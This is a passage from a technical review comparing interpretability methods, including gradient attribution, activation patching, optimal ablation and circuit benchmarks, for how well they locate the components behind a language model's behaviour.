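A component's exact effect can vary from prompt to prompt, so even a perfect estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small on each of many prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, so a connection with an average effect of 0.2 would typically range from about 0.1 to 0.3. For attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

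Méloux and colleagues interpret the difference as noise added by the gradient approximation. Some of it may come from the measure itself, since dividing by the mean gives a high figure for any connection whose average score is close to zero. The gradient scores generally had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects. Connections with average scores near zero are also the least likely to matter in an audit.

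The variation affects which circuits the methods find. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each set of prompts, allowing repeats, and found a circuit for each sample using integrated gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

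Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. For the task of completing a range of years, the method found a circuit of either 10 or 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, depending on how the researchers chose replacement values and combined scores across prompts. The two circuits shared only three connections, although each gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of prompts. An auditor would form a very different idea of how the model does the task depending on which circuit they saw. The overlaps were just as low on the name task, but those circuits' answers differed from the full model's on about 70% of prompts or more, so comparing them reveals little about the true mechanism.

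Méloux and colleagues used gradient methods to find all these circuits, so their results don't show that exact patching would give more stable ones. Patching would remove the approximation error, but the exact effects would still vary between prompts, and the auditor would still have to choose replacement values and a cut-off. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts is a sensible check for either kind of method.

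### Beyond controlled next-word tasks

The language studies mostly use short prompts for which one next word is clearly right. A study of two robot-control models suggests that gradients may be more or less reliable in other settings. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered written instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the running sum in the part of each model that generates movements. The gradient estimates closely tracked the exact effects in one model, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5. The two models differ in several ways, so it is unclear why the results differed. The researchers also used gradients to choose which layers to patch, so the comparison could not reveal an important layer that the gradients had missed.

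Harmful behaviour in a chatbot adds difficulties that don't arise in next-word tests. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of words, and patching a component early in the answer can change the first few words, so the model continues from different text. A gradient calculated on the original answer doesn't include the effect of that new text. A harmful request and a harmless one may also differ in many words, so patching can change activations more than swapping one name does, and larger changes make the estimates less accurate. Zhang and Wang tested some prompts that named different landmarks, but measured only the next word. Both Zhang and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text remains untested.

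An auditor can check whether the gradient's accuracy on the name task carries over to the behaviour under investigation by patching a random sample of components there, such as the 64 neurons per layer in Guided-AP. This directly measures the gradient's typical error on that behaviour, but a sample that small would probably miss a handful of badly underestimated components. The random-group test from Kramár and colleagues is better suited to finding those, because each run patches many of the remaining components at once.

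## Whether ablation can serve as the standard

If an auditor patches a head and the metric falls by 0.2, that drop is the actual effect of the patch, even if a gradient estimate differs. But the auditor usually wants to know how much the head contributes when the model runs normally. That number can be different, because later components respond to the change and the replacement value may itself disturb them.

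### Self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early sign of this problem. To find out how common such compensation is, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured two effects for every attention and feed-forward layer. The direct effect is what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they patch in the layer's output from 15 other prompts.

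For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later layers. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly added 1 to the logit would get an ablation score of about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads.

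The two responses affect an audit differently. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. The head's net contribution in an ordinary run is 0.3, and ablation correctly gives 0.3. Now suppose instead that a backup head adds nothing in ordinary runs but adds 0.7 when the first head is ablated. Ablation gives 0.3 again, although the first head contributed the full 1 in the ordinary run. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare the later components' contributions before and after the ablation.

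Cancellation seems to be common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Varying the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, which is a problem because the field has tested so many of its methods on that model.

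In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. An auditor therefore can't correct ablation scores by multiplying them all by the same factor.

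Some of the repair comes from the normalisation described earlier rather than from a backup component. When removing a head shrinks the running sum, normalisation enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and normalisation enlarges everything by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which normalisation raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Normalisation affects a difference between two logits less, because 2% of the 3.337 difference in the John and Mary example is only 0.07.

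The choice of replacement also affects this. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the sum shrank every time when its output was replaced with zeros, 99% of the time with the mean, and 91% of the time with a value from unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation.

They also argue that self-repair does limited harm to a search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so most of them still rank near the top even if self-repair halves their scores. The search is more likely to miss borderline components, and it would miss a head whose removal the model fully compensates for.

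Gradients share part of this problem. The derivative already includes any response that is proportional to the change, such as the cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues measured. But it can miss a backup head that becomes active only after the first head is ablated. In that case the gradient overstates the effect of ablation but may be closer to what the first head contributes in an ordinary run. Some of the disagreement between gradient estimates and exact effects may reflect self-repair, so an auditor shouldn't automatically treat all of it as error in the gradient.

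### The replacement value and the metric

Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject's name, but an investigator can instead swap the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring feed-forward layers produced a clear peak around layer 16. Earlier researchers had cited results like this to say that facts are stored there. With swapped subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out.

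Results on the name task suggest why. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name normally give it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attend to the other name in the same way, as they should. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovers the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. The noise seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information, so an auditor who used noise would underrate the heads that direct attention.

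Even with a swap, the results depend on which word is changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the copying heads when they changed the repeated name at its second mention. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three main copying heads. Attribution patching is equally sensitive to this choice because it starts from the same pairs of prompts.

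Probability is a risky metric because it can't fall below zero. In the restoration test on the name task, the right name starts with an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head that works against it can lower the probability by at most 0.03. One such head in the last layer lowered it by 0.022. Detection required a drop of 0.027, so the researchers missed this head with probability but found it with the logit difference.

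A gradient estimate is not limited by the floor at zero because it extrapolates in a straight line. If ablating a head lowers the log probability by 3, the gradient of the probability would predict a fall of 0.09 from a starting value of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, but the estimate still puts the head on the shortlist.

Zhang and Nanda also examined restoring several adjacent layers together. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the highest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the highest sum of single-layer effects. Layers in a window can reinforce one another's effects, so a peak shows that the window as a whole matters but is only weak evidence about its middle layer.

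### Choosing the least disruptive replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing gives later layers false information, as when a head that should output "Mary" outputs "John", or produces a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion is relevant to an auditor asking how well the model could do without the component.

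Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model).

The average is over the test prompts, and L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's, for example by KL divergence. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less average damage than a*, the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they do at least as much damage as a*. Using a value from a random prompt does, on average, the average damage of many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. Since a* contains no information about the particular prompt, any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

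The extra damage was large. For the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task, Li and Janson found:

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Value from a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
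| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean replacement and nearly nine tenths of the damage from replacement with zeros. Patching from a matched prompt performs well, which supports using it as the reference in tests of gradient estimates. Optimal ablation ranks components similarly and doesn't require a matched prompt.

Optimal ablation also made causal tracing more precise in GPT-2 XL. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. The highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little here, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise.

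But an auditor has to choose the test prompts carefully. If a component has the same value on every prompt, the best constant is that value, and the component scores zero. A head that signals that a request is harmful could look irrelevant in a test containing only harmful requests. Mean replacement has the same weakness, and including harmless requests in the average would help with both.

A larger difficulty for avoiding gradients is that Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent. A single head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, and a search without gradients would have to test each candidate set of 64 on many prompts. ACDC can't use the method in practice, because the best constants change with every connection it deletes. A learned mask can use it, because training can adjust the mask and the constants together. So the replacement that arguably isolates deletion best is, in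 practice, a gradient method.

### Patching a direction

A concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations rather than to one neuron or head. An auditor can patch just that direction by replacing the activation's component along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

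Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three neurons with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes from the third alone. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would give, even though the two patched neurons contribute nothing in ordinary runs. This happens because the first neuron differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction uses that difference to change the second neuron, which can affect the output.

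Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching this direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%, so the layer doesn't normally carry this signal to the output. Many such directions can exist because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to a running sum of 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions with no effect. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that has no effect, patching the rest cut the lead by only 13.5%. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A direction in the running sum passed the same checks, with the lead falling by well over 100% in every version.

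In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test of removing the ineffective part of a direction also rejects sound directions. In the copying network, they apply it to the third neuron and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining part of the direction to unit length, which patching requires. With the length corrected, the neurons become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes. The misleading direction passes too, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

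Other parts of the reply are stronger. The patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one whose patch consistently removes nearly half the lead still matters. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed which city the model gave for a landmark, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just produce the answer it was trained on. Neither objection explains why patching one direction in GPT-2 small had a large effect when patching the whole layer did not. An auditor can run that comparison with one extra forward pass per prompt.

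Using gradients doesn't prevent this error. In the copying network, the change in the neurons is (4, 0, 4) and the gradient is (0, 2, 1). Along the misleading direction, the gradient estimate is (4/√2) × (2/√2) = 4, which equals the effect of the patch. If the auditor scores the three neurons separately, both methods correctly give 0, 0 and 4. The error comes from searching all possible directions for one that changes the output, which gradient descent makes easy.

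### From location to repair

These results help to explain why causal tracing was almost no help to Hase and colleagues in choosing which layer to edit. Their editing method, ROME, makes a simple change to the weights of one feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues show that this change is often close to an intervention along a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the interventions almost completely stopped inserting the new fact. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a normally unused path through a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

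The near-zero correlation may also be due to flaws in the tracing, which relied on noise and on windows of several layers. Both can reshape the peak, so a better measure of location might be more informative.

Wang and Veitch found that edits at random heads often work as well as edits at located ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made a similar comparison for further training, a more common way to repair a model than overwriting one fact. They trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic and tried to preserve its accuracy on general science questions. One version updated every weight, another updated only the 800 components in the arithmetic circuit, and a third updated 800 random components with the same balance of attention and feed-forward parts. Training the circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training the random components. The benefit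 seems to have come from changing fewer weights.

They attribute this to the circuit moving during training. When they let all the weights change, the important connections shifted substantially, even on tasks the model could already do well. Attention components shifted more than feed-forward ones. If training would have moved the task to new components, freezing those components hinders learning. Larger circuits did beat random selections of the same size, perhaps because they included more of the components that the task would later use.

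Locating components helped slightly in making a model forget hazardous biology. Forgetting, measured as the share of questions the model got wrong, was 0.736 with located components, 0.716 with random ones and 0.685 with all weights. Accuracy on the questions it was meant to retain was 0.457, 0.441 and 0.467, respectively. On a pattern-copying task that depends mainly on attention, forgetting was almost the same with located components (0.955) as with random ones (0.952). Chen and colleagues conclude that locating components is more useful for factual knowledge, which depends more on the slower-moving feed-forward layers. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one task of each kind.

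Gradient methods have this problem too, because Chen and colleagues found their circuits with Edge Pruning, the learned mask described earlier. They report that components chosen by gradients did better than those chosen by interventions on a measure of how far the circuit moves. This is plausible, since a gradient of the training loss shows which weights training will change first, but a circuit that moves less isn't necessarily a better place for a repair. On arithmetic, it clearly helped to train the whole model, find the circuit in the result, and then train only those components in the original model, though an auditor who did this would have to train the model twice.

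## Benchmarks that remove many components, and models whose answer is known

An auditor with a ranked list of components will usually want to remove or retrain several of them together. Because components interact, the auditor can't tell from single ablations, even exact ones, what the combined effect will be. Researchers have therefore tested rankings by removing many components at once and comparing the result with the scores. They have also built models in which they already know where a behaviour is located, so they can test rankings without relying on ablation.

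### Predicting the effect of random removals

The scores that COAR, the regression on random ablations, gives to a group of components are meant to add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Shah and colleagues checked this on three image classifiers.

| Model | Components | Share ablated in each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
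| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

The behaviour metric was the right class's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong class. After fitting the scores for an image, the researchers ablated new random groups of components, predicted the metric for each group by adding up scores, and correlated the predictions with the measured values. They compared COAR with single ablation and with three gradient methods. One multiplies the gradient by the change in the weights, as attribution patching does with the change in activations. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, are based on integrated gradients.

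In ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results. Single ablation came second with 0.34, ahead of all three gradient methods. The two based on integrated gradients had low correlations in all three models. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit would explain about 42% of the variation for COAR and 12% for single ablation. COAR's predictions also stayed fairly accurate when the test removed more filters than in training. In ResNet-18, its correlation was 0.74 when the test removed 10% of the filters and 0.68 when it removed 15%.

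The test suits COAR, however. Five percent of ResNet-50's filters is 1,136, and a filter's effect in a network missing that many can differ greatly from its effect in an intact one. COAR learned its scores from networks missing the same number. For an auditor who plans to remove one filter from an intact network, single ablation would be better because it measures that effect exactly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding gradients, because none of the gradient methods calculated gradients in networks with random components missing.

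COAR's accuracy takes a lot of computation. A single-ablation sweep of ResNet-50 takes 22,720 runs per image, less than a quarter of COAR's 100,000. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still did better than the other methods with between half and a fifth as many runs. A fifth would be 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than the sweep.

### Keeping a small circuit

Another test removes nearly everything. The investigator keeps only the highest-ranked connections, replaces the rest with their values on the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is

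faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m for the full model − m with everything replaced).

Faithfulness is the recovery score from the restoration test, applied to a whole circuit. In the example with John and Mary, a circuit with m = 2 would have a faithfulness of about 0.8.

Hanna and colleagues used this test to compare exact patching, attribution patching and integrated gradients on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored all 32,491 connections with each method, then built circuits of increasing size with a greedy search that favoured high scores. Exact patching did best on the name task. Its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. This gap appeared when they scored connections by their effect on the logit difference, but not when they used KL divergence.

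Exact patching had no such lead on most of the other tasks. On prompts such as "diamonds, and other", which should end in "gems", integrated gradients found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections. With the same number of connections, attribution patching got only halfway to full faithfulness, and neither version of exact patching matched integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues caution that the integrated gradients circuit may have performed well by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

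Attribution patching failed on subject–verb agreement. Its circuits of 100 and 200 connections contained no complete route from input to output, so deleting the dead ends left nothing. The other methods all gave a high score to an essential connection, the one from the token vectors to the first feed-forward block.

Integrated gradients found better circuits than attribution patching, even though its scores were not consistently closer to the exact effects. Its ranking was closer to the exact ranking than attribution patching's was only among roughly the top 50 connections. A few essential connections seem to determine whether a small circuit works, so a method can make large errors on the other connections and still find a good circuit.

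### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends this kind of test to more models and tasks. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are the name task, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark tests a model only on tasks it can do reasonably well, so it uses GPT-2 small only for the name task. Each prompt has a fixed contrasting prompt, so no method can gain an advantage by choosing better pairs. Final scores come from a private test set.

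The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. It then calculates two scores:

- The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that promote the right answer.
- The *circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and a circuit loses points for exceeding the full model's performance as well as for falling short of it.

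If a random ranking's faithfulness stayed at 0 until the circuit included half the connections, then rose steadily to 1, its distance would be 0.75 (0.5 from the first half and 0.25 from the second). The random rankings in the benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a transformer to do the name task with a circuit they had specified. Because they knew the circuit, they could check the ranking directly, using the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit outranks a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average. The table covers the settings in which they ran exact patching, with this probability in the last column and the circuit–model distance in the others.

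| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
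| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average across the models and tasks, and the version that blends activations did almost as well. The learned mask used too much memory for the larger models, and exact patching took too long to run on Gemma and Llama.

Exact patching was marginally the best method on GPT-2 small but by far the worst of the causal methods on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They gave exact patching fewer examples because it was slow, and scoring each connection separately may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because attribution patching also scores connections separately and did much better.

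Exact patching's score of 0.28 on the known circuit is even odder. Too few examples should move a ranking's score towards 0.5, but a score of 0.28 means that patching tended to rank the circuit's connections below the others. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods. The cause could therefore be a weakness of patching, but it could equally be an error in the sign of the scores or a circuit whose connections mostly lower the metric. The random ranking scored 0.44, averaged over three attempts, which also suggests that the results on this one model are noisy.

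The choice of unit mattered as much as the choice of method. When Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to score whole heads and feed-forward blocks instead of connections, the distance on the name task in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.36. Including a head in a circuit means including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small. The replacement value mattered too. The distance was 0.28 with averages in place of values from the contrasting prompt, and 0.29 with optimal constants. The test uses contrasting prompts and so favours methods that do the same, which is why this result doesn't contradict Li and Janson's case for optimal constants.

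A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for finding which features of an activation vector carry a piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers patch only those features from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. For answer position in Gemma-2, patching directions trained by gradient descent succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over layers. Patching a learned selection of neurons or other single entries in the vector succeeded 56% of the time, a learned selection of sparse-autoencoder latents 48%, and the whole vector 43%. The latents were no better than single entries on most of the other tasks either, so an auditor can't assume that latents will isolate a behaviour better than single entries do.

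### What a score of 5.6 means

Matryoshka Attribution, the learned mask that ranks components for every circuit size at once, later took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average circuit performance ratio of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the circuits' margin in favour of the right answer, averaged over all sizes, equalled the full model's. At 5.6, it was more than five times as large. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can increase the margin, and the mask's training rewards this because it maximises the logit difference. An auditor could use such a ranking to find components that promote a harmful answer, but a circuit that produces the answer far more strongly than the model does is a poor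 description of the model's normal behaviour.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in the metric. Since faithfulness has no upper limit, very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. The area also gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the weight goes to circuits with more than 50% of the connections, and less than 1% goes to circuits with up to 1% of them. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because the largest circuits contain nearly the whole model. The circuit–model distance gives the same weight to each size, so it shares the second flaw.

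Their alternative, *compactness*, measures how often the circuit still ranks the original prompt's answer above the contrasting prompt's. It averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. It overtook integrated gradients when the researchers trained it more often on small circuits. The large lead on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which method would give an auditor the best short list.

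Arora and colleagues also patched each component separately and ranked the components by exact effect. This ranking did significantly worse on the benchmark's metric than the one from Matryoshka Attribution. For whole heads and feed-forward blocks, however, the two rankings were similar to each other and to those from AttnLRP and the other learned masks. When there are few components, an auditor without access to gradients can therefore patch each one and get much the same ranking as the strongest gradient methods produce.

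The weaker gradient methods' results differed from this group's mainly on feed-forward blocks, and hardly at all on attention heads. One likely reason is that replacing a whole block is a larger change than replacing one head, which makes gradient estimates less accurate. The first feed-forward block may also account for some of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' study, it was the only one GPT-2 small needed for the name task, and attribution patching missed its connection to the input on subject–verb agreement.

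Both COAR and Matryoshka Attribution learn from models with many components removed, which may be why both do better than single ablation on tests of joint removal. Neither team compared its method with the other's. Their computing requirements grow very differently with the number of components. COAR needs roughly as many runs as there are components. For Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues trained masks over the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each neuron separately at every token. Training took 5,000 steps, equivalent to about 20,000 forward passes.

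### Text planted in chosen neurons

Except for the one model with a specified circuit, all these benchmarks judge a ranking by intervening on the model. Judging it against another attribution method would be no better because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, that would measure only whether the two methods agree. Planting a behaviour in a chosen part of the model provides an independent standard.

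Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted sentences in four language models (*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*). The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% or 1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. In GPT-2 small, 0.1% is 37 neurons.

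They then tried to find the planted neurons with five methods. One ablates each neuron separately by setting it to zero, and another uses integrated gradients with 20 steps. Two others learn a mask. Slimming starts with every neuron intact and penalises the size of the mask, while Hard Concrete adds random noise during training, as Edge Pruning does. The last method scores neurons by how active they are, without using interventions or gradients. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method ranked in the top 0.1% of the whole model, when 0.1% of the model's neurons had been planted.

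| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 51.2 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 28.7 |
| Slimming | 62.7 | 18.1 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| Single ablation | 57.4 | 14.7 | 16.4 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 36.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Activity | 9.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Single ablation found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients in all three models where the researchers ran both. It did about as well as the learned masks in GPT-2 small but much worse than the better mask in the larger models. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they learn to remove many neurons together, while the other methods treat each one separately.

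Part of the difficulty was comparing scores between layers. All the methods gave higher scores to neurons in early layers, so the top of a single model-wide ranking contained hardly any from late layers. Choosing the top 0.1% within each layer instead raised the recall of integrated gradients in GPT-2 small from 36% to about 54%. An auditor who ranks neurons should look at the highest-scoring ones in each layer as well as overall.

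The methods also differed widely in running time. On one graphics processor, scoring every neuron in Pythia-6.9B for a single memorised passage took about 12 seconds with Slimming, one minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and 8.5 hours with single ablation. Single ablation would have taken nearly six months for all 500 passages, so the researchers left it out for this model.

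### From planted text to memorised text

Chang and colleagues ran a second test on text that the models had memorised during their original training, such as famous quotations, addresses and website boilerplate. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the researchers located neurons for one passage, set them to zero, and measured how much of that passage and of the other memorised passages the model could still reproduce. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons.

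| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, others | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Single ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Activity | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The learned masks erased more of the target than single ablation did, even though single ablation ranks neurons by the same operation that the test uses. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients also erased more than single ablation. Chang and colleagues conclude that a neuron's individual effect doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many neurons.

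The masks also did more damage to other passages, partly because they erased more of the target passage. It is fairer to compare settings that erase about the same amount. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.0 points on the target passage and 3.7 on other passages. Removing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by 30.3 points on the target and 2.1 on other passages. Integrated gradients was therefore more selective, although it required removing five times as many neurons. The masks' training objective covered only the target passage, so it did not penalize choosing neurons that also mattered for other passages.

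Removing the neurons for one memorised passage often damaged recall of related text. Removing those for one address made the model worse at recalling other addresses, and the same small set of neurons affected recall of both the signs of the zodiac and the order of the planets. The methods may have failed to separate these memories, or the model may store them in shared neurons, in which case no method could separate them. Memorised text also seemed to be spread over many layers. Removing neurons throughout the model erased a passage much more effectively than removing the same number from one layer, except in the earliest layers, where removal damaged everything.

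The two tests ranked the five methods in broadly the same order, which is the best evidence here that planted answers can be informative about learned ones. But they agree only on which methods are better, not on how well each works. A method with 50% recall on planted neurons wouldn't necessarily find half the neurons behind a naturally memorised passage.

### How far planted answers resemble learned ones

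Boglioni and colleagues criticise Chang and colleagues' planting because it trained only the chosen weights, on one sentence with no ordinary text mixed in, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights while the model learns many things at once. This may produce an unusually concentrated memory that is easy to find. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the chosen neurons may not have contributed to the memory, so a method may be right to rank them low.

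Boglioni and colleagues' own planted models are closer to ordinary training. They mixed the invented personal details into billions of tokens of other text. The other text could update every weight, but the details about each group of people could update only the 5% of weights assigned to that group. A classifier could hardly distinguish the chosen weights from the others by their values. One of the forgetting methods that missed those weights uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to edit.

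This result is weaker evidence against gradient attribution than it may appear, because the researchers didn't rank the weights by attribution score. They measured which weights changed when a method made the model forget, and many different weight changes can stop a model from giving an answer. It is also unclear whether scattered weights are a better model of learned behaviour than whole neurons. Boglioni and colleagues warn that memories in ordinary models may not be localised.

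Planting can determine the method a model uses as well as where it stores its memories. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a simple algorithm with a known circuit. ACDC, which deletes connections by exact intervention, recovered the circuits about as well as integrated gradients, with no statistically significant difference. Both forward-only and gradient methods can therefore work when there are few components. ACDC also did substantially better than subnetwork probing, an older learned mask, so learned masks don't always have the advantage they had in Chang and colleagues' tests. The 86 models are stronger evidence about exact interventions than the single known circuit on which Mueller and colleagues' exact patching did badly.

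However, each of these transformers does only one thing, while a language model has many abilities that may share components. A method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to work on a large one, but success on them is much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an audit.

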